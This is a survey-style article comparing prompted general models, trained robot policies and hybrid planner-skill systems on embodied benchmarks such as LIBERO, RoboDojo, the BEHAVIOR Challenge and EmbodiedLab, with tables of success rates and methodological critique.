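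Policies that memorize and policies that adapt can both score high on LIBERO. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the positions where a separate VLA usually succeeded. X-VLA and π0.5 both scored about 98% in the standard positions, but in the new ones X-VLA scored 22.1% and π0.5 scored 89.5%. In these tests, the robot looked at the scene again after every ten actions. With π0.5's default of fifty, its score in the new positions was 40.2%, so how robust the same weights appear can depend on this software setting.

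Ide and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 further on single tasks. On one task, success stayed at 100% in the standard positions but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% in new ones. Success in new positions fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe. This is the most direct evidence that specialization can reduce flexibility a model already had. The size of the loss depends on the training data, and it averaged only 6.6 points with the benchmark's own human demonstrations.

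More varied data can also prevent much of the problem. Chen, Hou and colleagues trained a physical robot arm on 400 demonstrations. When all 400 used one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with the object in a new position. When they covered four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and in 35 when training also paired demonstrations that had the same instruction but different movements. *RageVLA* (2026) gives its policy a list of detected object positions, and the policy still succeeded 96.5% of the time when objects in one group of LIBERO tasks were swapped. With false positions in the list, the rate fell to 3%, confirming that the policy was using them.

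### Whether prompted agents lose less

A prompted agent has no stored movement for a LIBERO task, so moving the objects should reduce its performance only slightly, though that performance may be too low to be useful even before they are moved. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested CaP-Agent0, in which commercial models from late 2025 write programs that call vision and motion-planning software. *RHO* (2026) describes another coding agent, which was automatically revised over 63 generations without any training of weights on LIBERO. The table shows averages over three LIBERO-PRO task groups.

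| Agent | Objects traded places (%) | New task requested (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained | 25 | 1 | Fu and colleagues |
| π0.5, trained | 33 | 28 | Chen, Hou and colleagues |
| CaP-Agent0, prompted | 20 | 16 | Fu and colleagues |
| RHO, prompted and revised | 39 | 51 | *RHO* |

The two rows for π0.5 show very different scores on new tasks. Chen, Hou and colleagues had corrected how LIBERO-PRO's software delivers instructions to the model, which may explain much of the difference. If it does, CaP-Agent0's apparent advantage on new tasks disappears. RHO scores higher than π0.5 in both columns, but its many revisions make it more like the agents with refined written advice than like a plain prompt. Fu and colleagues give no score for CaP-Agent0 on unchanged LIBERO tasks, so the drop in its score on the changed tasks is unknown.

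A trained planner can also keep its lead over a prompted one when the scene changes. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter planner went from 18.1% to 71.0% on LIBERO-PRO after SFT and RL, while a prompted 27-billion-parameter planner scored 57.9% and a VLA on its own scored 50.0%. The small planner was trained on runs by the larger one, which had a memory attached, so some of its gain probably comes from knowledge of this benchmark.

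*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) compared newer commercial models with a trained policy, π0.5, fine-tuned on 5,000 demonstrations of tasks that require searching and testing. In kitchens whose styles were new to it, π0.5 solved 1 of 500 episodes, while the best prompted model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved 23.8%. The new kitchens are probably not the only cause of its low score, because π0.5 keeps no memory of what it has already searched.

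Prompted models thus score lower than good specialists on the specialists' own tasks but lose far less when the simulator changes. On EB-Habitat they lost at most 9 points, while RoboAgent lost 45. That result covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and it doesn't extend to every kind of change. New rooms barely affect either group. With new wording, both groups' scores drop in some cases and hold steady in others. Prompted agents can fail completely on a new type of task if their worked examples show a different type, as GPT-4 did on ALFWorld.

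No study covered here reports scores for both prompted planners and trained specialists before and after a change in task type or in object positions. LLaRP's comparison includes ChatGPT's score on new types of task but not on the training tasks. For object positions, a simple experiment would provide the missing scores by testing a prompted agent and a trained policy on LIBERO with objects in their standard positions and then moved, using the same step limit and camera images.

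## Single agents trained across many embodied tasks

RoboAgent's success rate fell sharply when it moved to a simulator it had not been trained on. One remedy is to train a single model on many simulators, robots and games at once, so that fewer settings are new to it. The risk is that such a generalist does worse on each task than a specialist.

### GEA: twelve datasets and one set of weights

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) describes GEA, a single agent trained at Apple across many embodied tasks. GEA starts from LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and uses the same weights to control robot arms, a wheeled robot, video games and phone apps.

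These settings require very different actions, but a language model can only produce tokens. The model can write a discrete action as words, such as "pick apple". For continuous movements, Szot and colleagues trained a small separate network that compresses each movement, a list of up to 21 numbers, into two tokens. Each token comes from its own set of 512, so the pair can express about 262,000 movements. The first token gives an approximate movement, and the second corrects most of the remaining error. The same network turns the tokens back into numbers for the robot.

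Training had two stages and took about three days on 64 graphics processors:

1. The model learned by SFT from 2.2 million successful trajectories in 12 datasets. More than half came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from 22 kinds of robot.
2. It then practised with PPO in three domains: picking up objects in the Habitat simulator, 16 Procgen video games, and LangR, which is short for Language Rearrangement, the benchmark from the LLaRP study. SFT on the original data continued alongside, with a tenth of the weight.

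The table compares GEA with the best specialist the researchers found for each benchmark. Scores are success rates, except on Procgen and Atari, where they are shares of an expert's score.

| Benchmark | GEA (%) | Best specialist (%) | Did GEA practise there by RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 94.7 | 84 | No |
| CALVIN (robot arm) | 90.0 | 82.4, or 92.2 with 3D data | No |
| ManiSkill (robot arm) | 13.6 | 47.8 | No |
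| Habitat Pick | 82.5 | 29, or 81.0 with the simulator's own data | Yes |
| Habitat Place | 93.5 | 95.5 with the simulator's own data | No |
| Habitat Nav (finding the way) | 62.5 | 72 | No |
| LangR (household planning) | 50.0 | 51 | Yes |
| Procgen (games) | 44.0 | 25 | Yes |
| Atari (games) | 32.7 | 85 | No |

GEA leads or nearly ties in all three domains where it practised in the environment. It lost heavily on ManiSkill and Atari, where it learned only by imitation and the specialists used RL. On ManiSkill, a specialist trained only by imitation scored 6.5%, half of GEA's score, while one that also used RL scored 47.8%. The Atari specialist used offline RL, which learns from recorded play, including bad play, without new practice. The table is therefore better evidence about training methods than about whether one model can cover many domains.

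It also uses a generous definition of a specialist, counting any one model trained on a whole benchmark. In Procgen, the expert that sets the 100% mark is a separate model for each game, and GEA scores 44% against these narrower specialists.

On AndroidControl, a test of operating phone apps, GEA scored 57.3% and GPT-4o scored 45%, even though a program marked the on-screen buttons for GPT-4o. These scores are the share of individual steps that match a recorded human session, so they don't show how many tasks either agent would finish.

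The best-known earlier generalist was Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022 and trained by imitation, without starting from a pretrained vision-language model. GEA beat Gato on Meta-World (94.7% against 87.0%), was about level on Atari (32.7% against 31%) and scored slightly lower on BabyAI, a grid-world test of following instructions (91.1% against 93.2%). On BabyAI, GEA had about a hundredth as many demonstrations and took images as input, while Gato received the state of the grid directly.

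### What GEA gained from shared data

Szot and colleagues tested whether data from one domain helps in another by training one model on all the domains and separate models on single domains. To save computing time, they used a much smaller base model (0.5 billion parameters) and about a third of the data, and they left out the RL stage.

| Training data | CALVIN | Habitat Pick | BabyAI | AndroidControl | Procgen |
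|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 48.0 | 57.0 | 84.7 | 50.5 | 24.5 |
| That domain only | 35.5 | 54.5 | 82.1 | 48.9 | 23.7 |

The shared model scored higher in every column, but only the CALVIN gain is clearly more than noise. Each score is based on about 200 episodes, and three training runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 46.5% and 53.0% on Habitat Pick.

CALVIN is also where one would expect shared data to help most, because it has only 18,000 demonstrations of its own and the pool contains over a million recordings of other robot arms. By contrast, nothing else in the pool resembles tapping through a phone app. The comparison leaves out ManiSkill and Atari, the two domains where GEA trails most, so it can't show whether shared data helped or hurt there.

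Pretraining mattered far more than the pooled data. After the same training on all domains, a model with the same architecture but random starting weights scored 0% on CALVIN, and one with only its vision part pretrained scored 13.0%. The single-domain models also started from the pretrained model, so each is a general model tuned for one domain.

### What GEA gained from practice

The second experiment compares the full-size model before and after the RL stage.

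| Stage | LangR | Habitat Pick | Procgen | Average of the other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.5 | 60.5 | 36.1 | 69.5 |
| After RL, with SFT continuing | 50.0 | 82.5 | 44.0 | 70.5 |

The LangR result shows that a model may learn little by copying a good agent. The 150,000 demonstrations came from an RL-trained policy in the LLaRP study, presumably LLaRP itself, which solved about 98% of its training instructions and 42% of new tasks in the earlier tests. A model trained only to imitate it solved 15.5%.

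Some of the 34-point gain on LangR may come from a longer memory rather than from RL. For RL training on LangR, the researchers also extended the model's memory from the last few camera images to 16, because the agent has to remember where it has already searched. They describe no such change for Habitat Pick, so its 22-point gain is cleaner evidence that RL helps.

In further tests on Habitat Pick with the small model, online RL raised the success rate from 57% after SFT to 83%. More SFT on 10,000 of the model's own successful attempts lowered the rate, and so did offline RL on 10,000 recorded attempts. RL on the original vision-language model, without the SFT stage, did not reach 57%.

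Practice in one domain can also make a generalist worse in another. GEA's Atari score fell from 40.3 to 32.7 during the RL stage, even though imitation of Atari recordings continued. The average of the other domains rose by a point, so it doesn't reflect this loss. Adding Atari to the RL stage might have prevented it, but the researchers judged that Procgen, a similar set of games, was a better use of the computing time. Each additional domain needs a simulator fast enough for millions of attempts, which phone apps and real robots don't offer.

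### Generalist robot policies on RoboDojo

In the two years since GEA, robotics has moved to VLAs, which developers pretrain on recordings from many robots and then fine-tune. Developers' own papers often compare VLAs under different conditions, so shared tests are more informative. In one such test, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 policies on the same 3,500 recordings, about 21 hours of a simulated two-armed robot. It ran most policies 150 times on each of 42 tasks, and also tested ten policies on 18 tasks with physical robots.

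In eight "open" tasks, the policy has to reach a goal that the recordings don't contain, using skills that they do contain.

| Policy | All simulated tasks (%) | Open tasks (%) | Physical robots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8 | 0.6 | not tested |
| Spatial Forcing, built on π0.5 | 8.0 | 1.6 | not tested |
| π0.5 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| X-VLA | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| π0, the predecessor of π0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
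| SmolVLA, one model per task | 0.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| ACT, one model per task | 0.3 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Expert human operators | 76.0 | 79.8 | 100 |

The leading generalists scored higher than the two single-task policies, and π0.5 scored about 20 times as high as ACT, an imitation method without broad robot pretraining. But eight other pretrained policies scored below ACT, so pretraining doesn't guarantee a better score. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of specialization, because ACT differs from π0.5 in size and pretraining as well as in scope, and nobody tested a version of π0.5 tuned separately for each task.

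All of the scores are so low that the ranking matters less than the gap between the policies and the human operators. A low score can also result from a poor training run. MolmoAct2 scored 0.38% in July, but the public leaderboard of 10 September listed it at 5.03%, which would have placed it among the top five policies in July. The leaderboard does not include a reason for the change, but it may be due to a better training recipe or a corrected interface.

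According to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 22.48% without training on the tasks, higher than any of the 40 trained policies on the September leaderboard.

### Two years of the BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in simulated household chores such as tidying books or cooking bacon. A wheeled robot with two arms must do the whole chore itself, from driving to gripping. Episodes take a person about six minutes on average. Entrants get 200 human demonstrations of each task. The organizers rank teams by Q-score, which gives partial credit in the same way as ALFRED's goal-condition success.

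The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge had 50 tasks and 18 entries. On its *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, had a Q-score of 0.260 on the hidden test and completed 12.4% of episodes. NVIDIA's team, Comet, came second with 0.251, and four entries scored zero.

Both leading teams fine-tuned π0.5. The winners' report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), reports that a smaller model of the same design, trained from scratch, gave no promising results. *Openpi Comet* (2025) found that pretraining on more of the contest's tasks produced successes on rare activities that combine several skills. Further training on the model's own successful attempts also helped.

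The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, including the original 50, and a shorter time limit. The scores below are for the hidden test.

| Place | Team | Q-score | Tasks completed (%) | Method as listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2 | Hierarchical system with recursive self-improvement |
| 2 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2 | World action model |
| 3 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6 | World action model |
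| 4 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0 | Action model with supervising agents |
| 5 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9 | The same team's action model alone |
| 6 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9 | VLA with recursive self-improvement |

A world action model (WAM) predicts future camera images together with the robot's movements. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed system, which starts from Cosmos 3, a general model that handles language, images, video and actions. The team used a version with 16 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on all 20,000 demonstrations, and then tuned it again for groups of tasks.

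The label in the table is the only information about the 2026 winner, so that entry can't count as evidence for either approach. The two leaders of 2025 and the runner-up of 2026 were all general models fine-tuned for the contest.

### One shared model against tuning by task

Two of the 2026 entrants measured what the extra, narrower tuning added to a model already fine-tuned on the whole contest.

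He and colleagues divided the 100 tasks into 17 groups and trained an adapter for each. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the model's original weights stay frozen. On the public test cases, the shared model completed 21.3% of episodes with a Q-score of 0.434, and the version with adapters completed 26.9% with a Q-score of 0.494.

They put similar tasks in different groups. Seventeen of the tasks begin in the same kitchen, where the robot's first view is nearly the same whichever chore it has to do, so they assigned each of these to a separate group. Adapters probably help partly by reliably indicating which task the robot is doing. The 2025 winners, who split 50 tasks among four versions of their model, also noticed that this reduced confusion between tasks. A generalist that followed its instructions better would need this help less.

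The adapters also added training. The shared model trained for 600,000 steps, or 6,000 per task. Each adapter then trained for another 40,000 steps on five or six tasks, or roughly 7,000 per task, partly on successful runs by the 2025 Comet system. Each task therefore received more than twice as much training, so the 5.6-point gain can't be credited to specialization alone.

The completion rate rose further, to 38.1%, when the team used the best-performing set-up for each task and added four more adapters, for picking up, placing, opening and closing. This gain was larger than the previous one. The four adapters were trained on demonstrations from all the tasks, so they are specialized by skill but not by task. Choosing set-ups on public test cases risks overfitting, but the final system did about as well on the hidden ones (0.615 against 0.613).

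*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the project behind both the fourth- and fifth-place teams. On 50 public tasks, the project's shared action model scored 0.452 and versions specialized by task scored 0.576. This 12-point gap is twice the one He and colleagues found. I would discount it somewhat because the project's specialized models scored 0.604 on all 100 public tasks, while the contest entry built on the same action model scored 0.495 on the hidden test. Either the models improved after the contest or the way they were selected favored the public cases.

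In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, the 2025 winners, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), replaced their four versions of π0.5 with one trained on all 100 tasks. Despite a shorter time limit, the single model achieved a Q-score of 0.371 on the previous year's 50 tasks, compared with 0.260 for the partly specialized model that had won. The researchers credit longer training, the 50 additional tasks, changes to the model and corrected bugs, but did not measure the effect of each separately.

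They also report that in 2025, their models trained on one task never tried to recover from a mistake, while the model trained on many made a few hesitant attempts. The 2026 model tries more often and with less hesitation, for example by picking up a beetroot it has dropped, although none of its training examples showed a recovery. This is probably because a hundred tasks contain many more situations than one, including some that resemble the aftermath of a mistake.

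Precise handling did not improve. In a review of ten tasks from both years, episodes that failed because steps were done in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7, while failures to grasp or place objects accurately stayed at around 30. Some of the improvement in ordering came from trimming the ends of demonstrations where the operator kept moving after finishing the task. Those endings had taught the 2025 model to stop too soon.

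The single model scored 0.392 on all 100 tasks, well behind the leaders, and the submission placed ninth even though GPT-6 Astra handled 14 of the tasks instead. Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *What Actually Matters?*, also fine-tuned π0.5, building on the 2025 winner, and reached 0.39. They tested earlier proposals for running such a model and collecting data for it, and found that these did not help equally on all 100 tasks.

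### A general model supervising a tuned one

In another arrangement, a fine-tuned policy handles the movements and a general model steps in when something goes wrong. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) pairs GPT-6 Astra in this way with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for RoboDojo. Over 50 episodes, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the executed movements and Astra generated or corrected the rest.

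The evidence on whether supervision helps is mixed. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, adding a supervising model, diagnostic tools and a trained correction module raised completion on the public BEHAVIOR tasks from 40.6% to 45.4%. Larchenko and colleagues tried a simpler scheme. One model watched the cameras, and GPT-6 Astra took over for short recoveries. They found no gain they could attribute to this scheme. After a recovery, control returned to a policy that still could not perform the difficult step.

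The correction module in the first system probably explains some of the difference, because it learns to turn advice into different movements. A lighter trained version also helped a real robot make coffee. After a failure at one step with the paper filter, the frozen policy completed the step in 14 of 100 retries without the module and 94 of 100 with it.

### More training or more tuning

One view of this evidence is that generalists only need more data and practice. GEA fell furthest behind specialists where it had no practice, and caught up where it had some. The 2026 BEHAVIOR model beat its predecessor with broader and longer training. There is also room for more training, since that model saw each demonstration frame about once, and He and colleagues expect longer training would have improved their own model.

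The other view is that a general base model tuned for each task will keep outperforming a single generalist. A better generalist is also a better starting point for tuning, so the tuned version should stay ahead on any fixed list of tasks. Both BEHAVIOR comparisons fit this view, as does GEA's weaker performance on Atari, since a separate adapter for each domain would have left the Atari skills unchanged.

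If tuning mainly supplies extra training and a cue about the current task, its benefit should shrink as the shared model improves, but it should persist if the tasks compete for the same weights. He and colleagues could have tested this by giving the shared model the 6,400 processor-hours that the adapters used, but they were short of time. Their shared model had already taken about 7,100 hours, more than GEA's entire training on 12 datasets.

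Contests favour tuning because they announce the tasks in advance and supply demonstrations of each. Larchenko and colleagues' model takes a learned code for one of the 100 tasks instead of an instruction, so it cannot be given a new task. He and colleagues' adapters also depend on knowing the task. Both systems are therefore general only across a fixed list of tasks. On RoboDojo's open tasks, which are not on the training list, the best of the 30 trained policies succeeded 1.7% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra later reached 31% without any training on RoboDojo.

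## Tests of 2026 frontier models as general robot agents

Two studies from October 2026 tested general models on a much wider range of tasks without training them on those tasks. One ran ten models on cases from dozens of existing benchmarks, and the other put seven models in a simulated science laboratory.

### Ten models on the same 1,000 cases

Huang and colleagues built Embodied Agent Arena from 32 existing benchmarks and a new one on geometry. In 660 of its 1,000 cases, the model answers a question about fixed images, such as how far an object has moved or where to grip a tool. Of the other 340, which require action, 157 test planning and 183 test manipulation. One manipulation case has a continuous score, and the other 182 are scored as success or failure.

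The harness is deliberately simple. The model writes Python code, and the harness runs it and includes the results and new images in the next request. The code can call any operation the original benchmark supplies, such as searching and navigating in ALFRED, but the researchers added no vision or control software of their own. In the household tasks, a model gets eight rounds of code and up to 120 environment steps, and one round can contain many actions. The benchmark's own program checks the final state.

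Seven of the models are closed: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and Qwen 3.8 Max from Alibaba. The other three have downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (17 October 2026 release) and the Qwen3.5 models with 397 billion and 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Planning, 157 tasks (%) | ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks solved, of 40 | Manipulation, 182 tasks (%) |
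|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.3 | 29 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1 | 30 | 44.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.7 | 13 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4 | 12 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.4 | 6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 44.6 | 7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 36.9 | 5 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2 | 5 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 19.1 | 4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 19.1 | 4 | 11.0 |

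On the 40 household tasks, which use camera images, Gemini 4 Argon and Astra solved 30 and 29, and no other model solved more than 13. The open-weight models solved 4 or 5 each. (Huang and colleagues' text gives a range of 4 to 8, but their results by benchmark add up to 4, 4 and 5.) Each model tried each task once, so chance could move a score near 73% by about 14 points either way. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are therefore effectively tied, but their lead over the other models is too large to be chance. All ten models worked under the same limits, so these scores compare models much more cleanly than the ALFWorld scores collected from separate papers.

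The overall planning scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because 94 of the 157 tasks come from ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, which describe the world in text or symbols. On the remaining 63 tasks, Astra scored 66.7%, Gemini 4 Argon 60.3% and Fable 33.3%. But Astra ran out of its allowance in all 11 of its household failures, so a longer limit might have raised its score.

Good perception was not enough for good planning. Qwen 3.8 Max and Astra answered similar shares of the spatial questions correctly (68.9% and 69.4%), but Astra completed more than twice as many planning tasks.

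The manipulation column is less reliable as a ranking. In CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm must reach five goals in order, Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek had up to 40 rounds and a fresh camera image every round, while Astra had 20 rounds. Nine of Fable's manipulation runs are missing and count as failures. RoboTwin 2.0 accounts for 50 of the 182 tasks, and Opus 5.5 did especially well on it. If each of the 13 benchmarks counts equally, Gemini 4 Argon leads Opus 5.5 by 47.4% to 44.5%. None of the ten models finished any of the five household chores from BEHAVIOR.

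### What went wrong between the action and the goal

One ALFRED task is to put soap in the bathtub. DeepSeek washed the soap but put it in the outer "Bathtub" instead of the inner "BathtubBasin" that the goal requires. The simulator accepted the command, but only one of the three goal conditions was met, and that was still the case when DeepSeek's eight rounds ran out. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then checked how the two objects were related and used two more actions to pick up the soap and put it in "BathtubBasin", which met all three conditions.

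A specialist trained on ALFRED would have seen this convention many times. A prompted model has to discover it during the episode unless the prompt explains it, and the arena's harness gives no such hints. Some of the arena's household failures therefore probably happen because the model lacks knowledge of the simulator that a page of written advice could supply.

Failures in CALVIN are harder to fix with advice. Of the 100 episodes across the ten models, 60 reached the first goal, 40 the second, 25 the third, 18 the fourth and 9 the fifth. At each stage, between 50% and 72% of the remaining episodes reached the next goal. To reach all five goals in 90% of episodes, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 98% of the time.

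Bad code explains only part of this. In 65 of the 100 episodes, the model wrote code that failed to run properly at least once. In 62 of those it later wrote code that ran cleanly, but only 3 episodes finished the sequence. Of the 30 episodes with no such error and a record of progress, 6 finished. Code can run without errors even when the gripper fails to grasp the object. In a separate task with a small sphere, DeepSeek brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of the point it had chosen above the sphere, but four later checks found no grasp, and the sphere had moved.

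The models recovered from code errors much more often in planning, where each action is a ready-made skill. The ten models together completed 100 of the 352 planning episodes that contained a code error (28%), compared with 5% in CALVIN. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that the remaining difficulty is mostly in physical control.

Eight planning cases asked the agent to find a piece of furniture and sit on it, and all ten models failed all eight. In seven of them, Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 cm of the target and issued the sit command. In one, it stopped after writing that it was seated. Huang and colleagues could not tell from the hidden check which posture or contact condition was missing. Because all 80 attempts failed and many came that close, the interface or the checking rule may be as responsible for the failures as the models.

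### Finding things out by acting

In the arena's household tasks, the goal already describes the final state, whereas the 35 tasks in *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) require the agent to learn something first. A simulated robot arm stands at a laboratory bench with three cameras. A typical task is to find the concentration of an acid. The agent has to choose a method, add another solution in measured amounts, read the pH meter through a camera and submit a number. The hidden quantity changes with every instance, so the model cannot recall the answer.

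Thirty tasks ask for a measurement, a prediction or a particular setting, and five ask for the best result the equipment allows, such as the truss bridge that carries the most load. For a task with scored quantities *j*, the error is

*e* = max over *j* of (error in *j* / tolerance for *j*),

and the run succeeds if *e* ≤ 1 and several other conditions hold. The readings that the agent cites must come from instruments it used in that episode, and it must put the bench back in order.

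With basic control, in which the model writes its own code for every joint position and gripper command, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 both scored 8.6%, Qwen 3.8 Max 2.9% and GLM-5.3-Flash 0%. The scores are consistent with two runs per task, in which case Opus 5.5's lead over Astra would be only four runs out of 70. Gao and colleagues also wrote a reference solution for each task that uses the same interface and has no access to the hidden quantities. These solutions met the tolerance on all 30 measurement-type tasks, so the equipment allows much higher scores.

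The most useful experiment removed parts of the agent's work on five of the tasks, one from each scientific discipline. The 27 tasks in the last row don't need a robot.

| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra (%) | DeepSeek (%) | Kimi K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Operate the equipment and read it; method supplied | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the method and read the instruments; every operation done for it | 90 | 80 | 70 |
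| Only read the instruments | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Only calculate, from readings supplied as text | 96 | 96 | 100 |

Giving the three models the method did not change their success rates, but carrying out the operations for them raised the rates from 20%, 0% and 0% to 90%, 80% and 70%. If each cell in the first four rows represents ten runs, which seems likely because the percentages are round, successes rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The models already knew the physics but could not get the arm to do what the experiment needed. Gao and colleagues also argue that a written procedure made agents less attentive, since success fell when they had both the method and the operations, but chance could explain that drop from 24 successes to 19.

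Giving the agents exact depth information and collision-free motion planning changed success by at most 10 points, because the agents still had to grasp and place objects themselves. Ready-made skills for grasping, carrying and pressing raised the four weaker models' success by 10 to 27 points on the measurement-type tasks. The researchers had extracted these skills as code from successful runs of the strongest agents.

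The models had weaknesses beyond manipulation. In about half of their failed runs, the three strongest models collected enough readings but then gave a wrong final number or did not put the bench back in order. On the five optimisation tasks, the models measured at most one design in 80% of runs, although finding the best one requires comparing several.

### Giving a model more than 100 tools

EmbodiedLab's simplest skills came from other agents' code. In May, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, collecting more than 100 tools for perception, scene tracking, planning and control. A tool can be a trained model, a standard algorithm or a short program. At each step, the agent can query one tool and read its output before choosing an action. The researchers compared eight models with and without the tools on EmbodiedBench, where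 GPT-4o had led the arm test with 28.9% in early 2025.

| Model | EB-ALFRED (%) | EB-Habitat (%) | EB-Navigation (%) | EB-Manipulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 → 76 | 48 → 64 | 46 → 83 | 31 → 37 |
| GPT-5 | 62 → 81 | 57 → 75 | 57 → 85 | 27 → 35 |
| Claude 4.6 | 81 → 92 | 67 → 77 | 62 → 85 | 37 → 38 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 20 → 72 | 23 → 39 | 42 → 80 | 19 → 27 |
| Average gain, all eight models (points) | 31 | 14 | 36 | 7 |

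Tools helped a great deal with household planning and navigation but very little with controlling the arm. In navigation, the eight models scored 35% to 62% without tools and 80% to 85% with them. With tools, a model with 8 billion parameters came within 5 points of GPT-5, so the navigation scores probably depended mostly on the tools.

On the long tasks in EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, scores with and without tools are identical in 14 of 16 comparisons. Separate runs on 50 tasks would almost never match that often. Either the agents called no tools on the long tasks, or the same runs appear in both rows. The result is therefore weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that tools do not help with long tasks.

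The same study tested three jobs on real robots: tidying a desk, using a balance scale and copying a structure of blocks. Every model failed all ten attempts at each job without tools and succeeded in 4 to 9 out of 10 with them. The complete failure without tools, across all 24 combinations of model and job, suggests that the models had no other workable way to move the arm. These tests therefore show that a general model can direct a real robot through a good interface, but they give little evidence of how much any particular tool adds.

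Agents also make errors when using tools. In a separate test, the best models picked the right tool from four candidates 74% of the time. In the arm tasks, 45% of failures happened because the agent didn't call a tool it needed. In EB-ALFRED, 47% of failures happened because the agent called a tool and then ignored its output.

### A general planner that calls trained skills

Since the weak point is movement, a natural remedy is to give movement to a policy trained for it and leave the rest to a general model. Such a system usually works in a loop:

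1. The planner reads the goal, looks at the camera images and picks the next step, such as "open the left drawer".
2. It calls a skill for that step. The skill may be a VLA or an ordinary program for reaching or grasping.
3. The skill controls the arm for a limited time, often adjusting many times a second, while the planner waits.
4. The harness returns new images and any error messages.
5. The planner judges whether the step worked, and then goes on, tries again or switches to a different skill.

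*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Huang et al., 2026) describes a system called PyRUA-Lean and reports measurements of each part. GPT-6 Astra writes Python programs that call robot operations, one of which can be RLDX-1, a trained policy with frozen weights. The paper gives results on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. "Atomic" tasks need a single skill, and "composite" tasks combine several.

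| System | 18 atomic tasks (%) | 32 composite tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PyRUA-Lean with the trained policy | 86.7 | 39.4 |
| PyRUA-Lean without it | 65.6 | 20.0 |

The trained policy cut failures on atomic tasks from 34% to 13% and nearly doubled success on composite ones. With five attempts per task, both differences are too large to be due to chance. But more than half of the composite attempts failed even with the policy, so a planner with good skills can still lose track of a long task.

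A model's score can depend heavily on the interface through which it controls the robot. On RoboDojo's 42 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% when it controlled the gripper directly and 51.6% through PyRUA-Lean, with no change to its weights. Using PyRUA-Lean, it did better on 34 tasks and worse on 2, and it beat every entry on the public leaderboard on 22 tasks.

In the arena, Astra solved none of its ten RoboCasa365 tasks. It would have solved about three at the success rates PyRUA-Lean reached without the trained policy. The two tests used different task instances, though, and the arena allowed 24 rounds and one hour, while PyRUA-Lean allowed 40 to 100 calls and two hours. A thin harness like the arena's is useful for comparing models but underestimates what each one can do.

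What the planner adds to trained skills depends heavily on whether it notices failures. If a skill succeeds with probability *q*, and the planner detects a failure with probability *d* and tries once more, the chance of completing the step is

*q* + (1 − *q*) · *d* · *q*.

If a job has four steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds 41% of the time without retries. If failed steps can be repeated and the planner retries each failure it notices once, success rises to 85% when it notices every failure and 60% when it notices half. Current models are also weak at detecting failures, as shown by the agents that incorrectly inferred they were sitting on the couch.

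Dividing the work this way lets each part learn from the data that suits it. The planner does not need thousands of robot recordings, and the policy does not need to learn where household objects are usually kept. Developers can also replace the planner with a newer model without retraining the policy, and when something fails, they can use the log of calls to see which part to examine. On RoboTwin 2.0, HarnessVLA, which directs a trained VLA in this way, beat the best VLA alone by 8 points.

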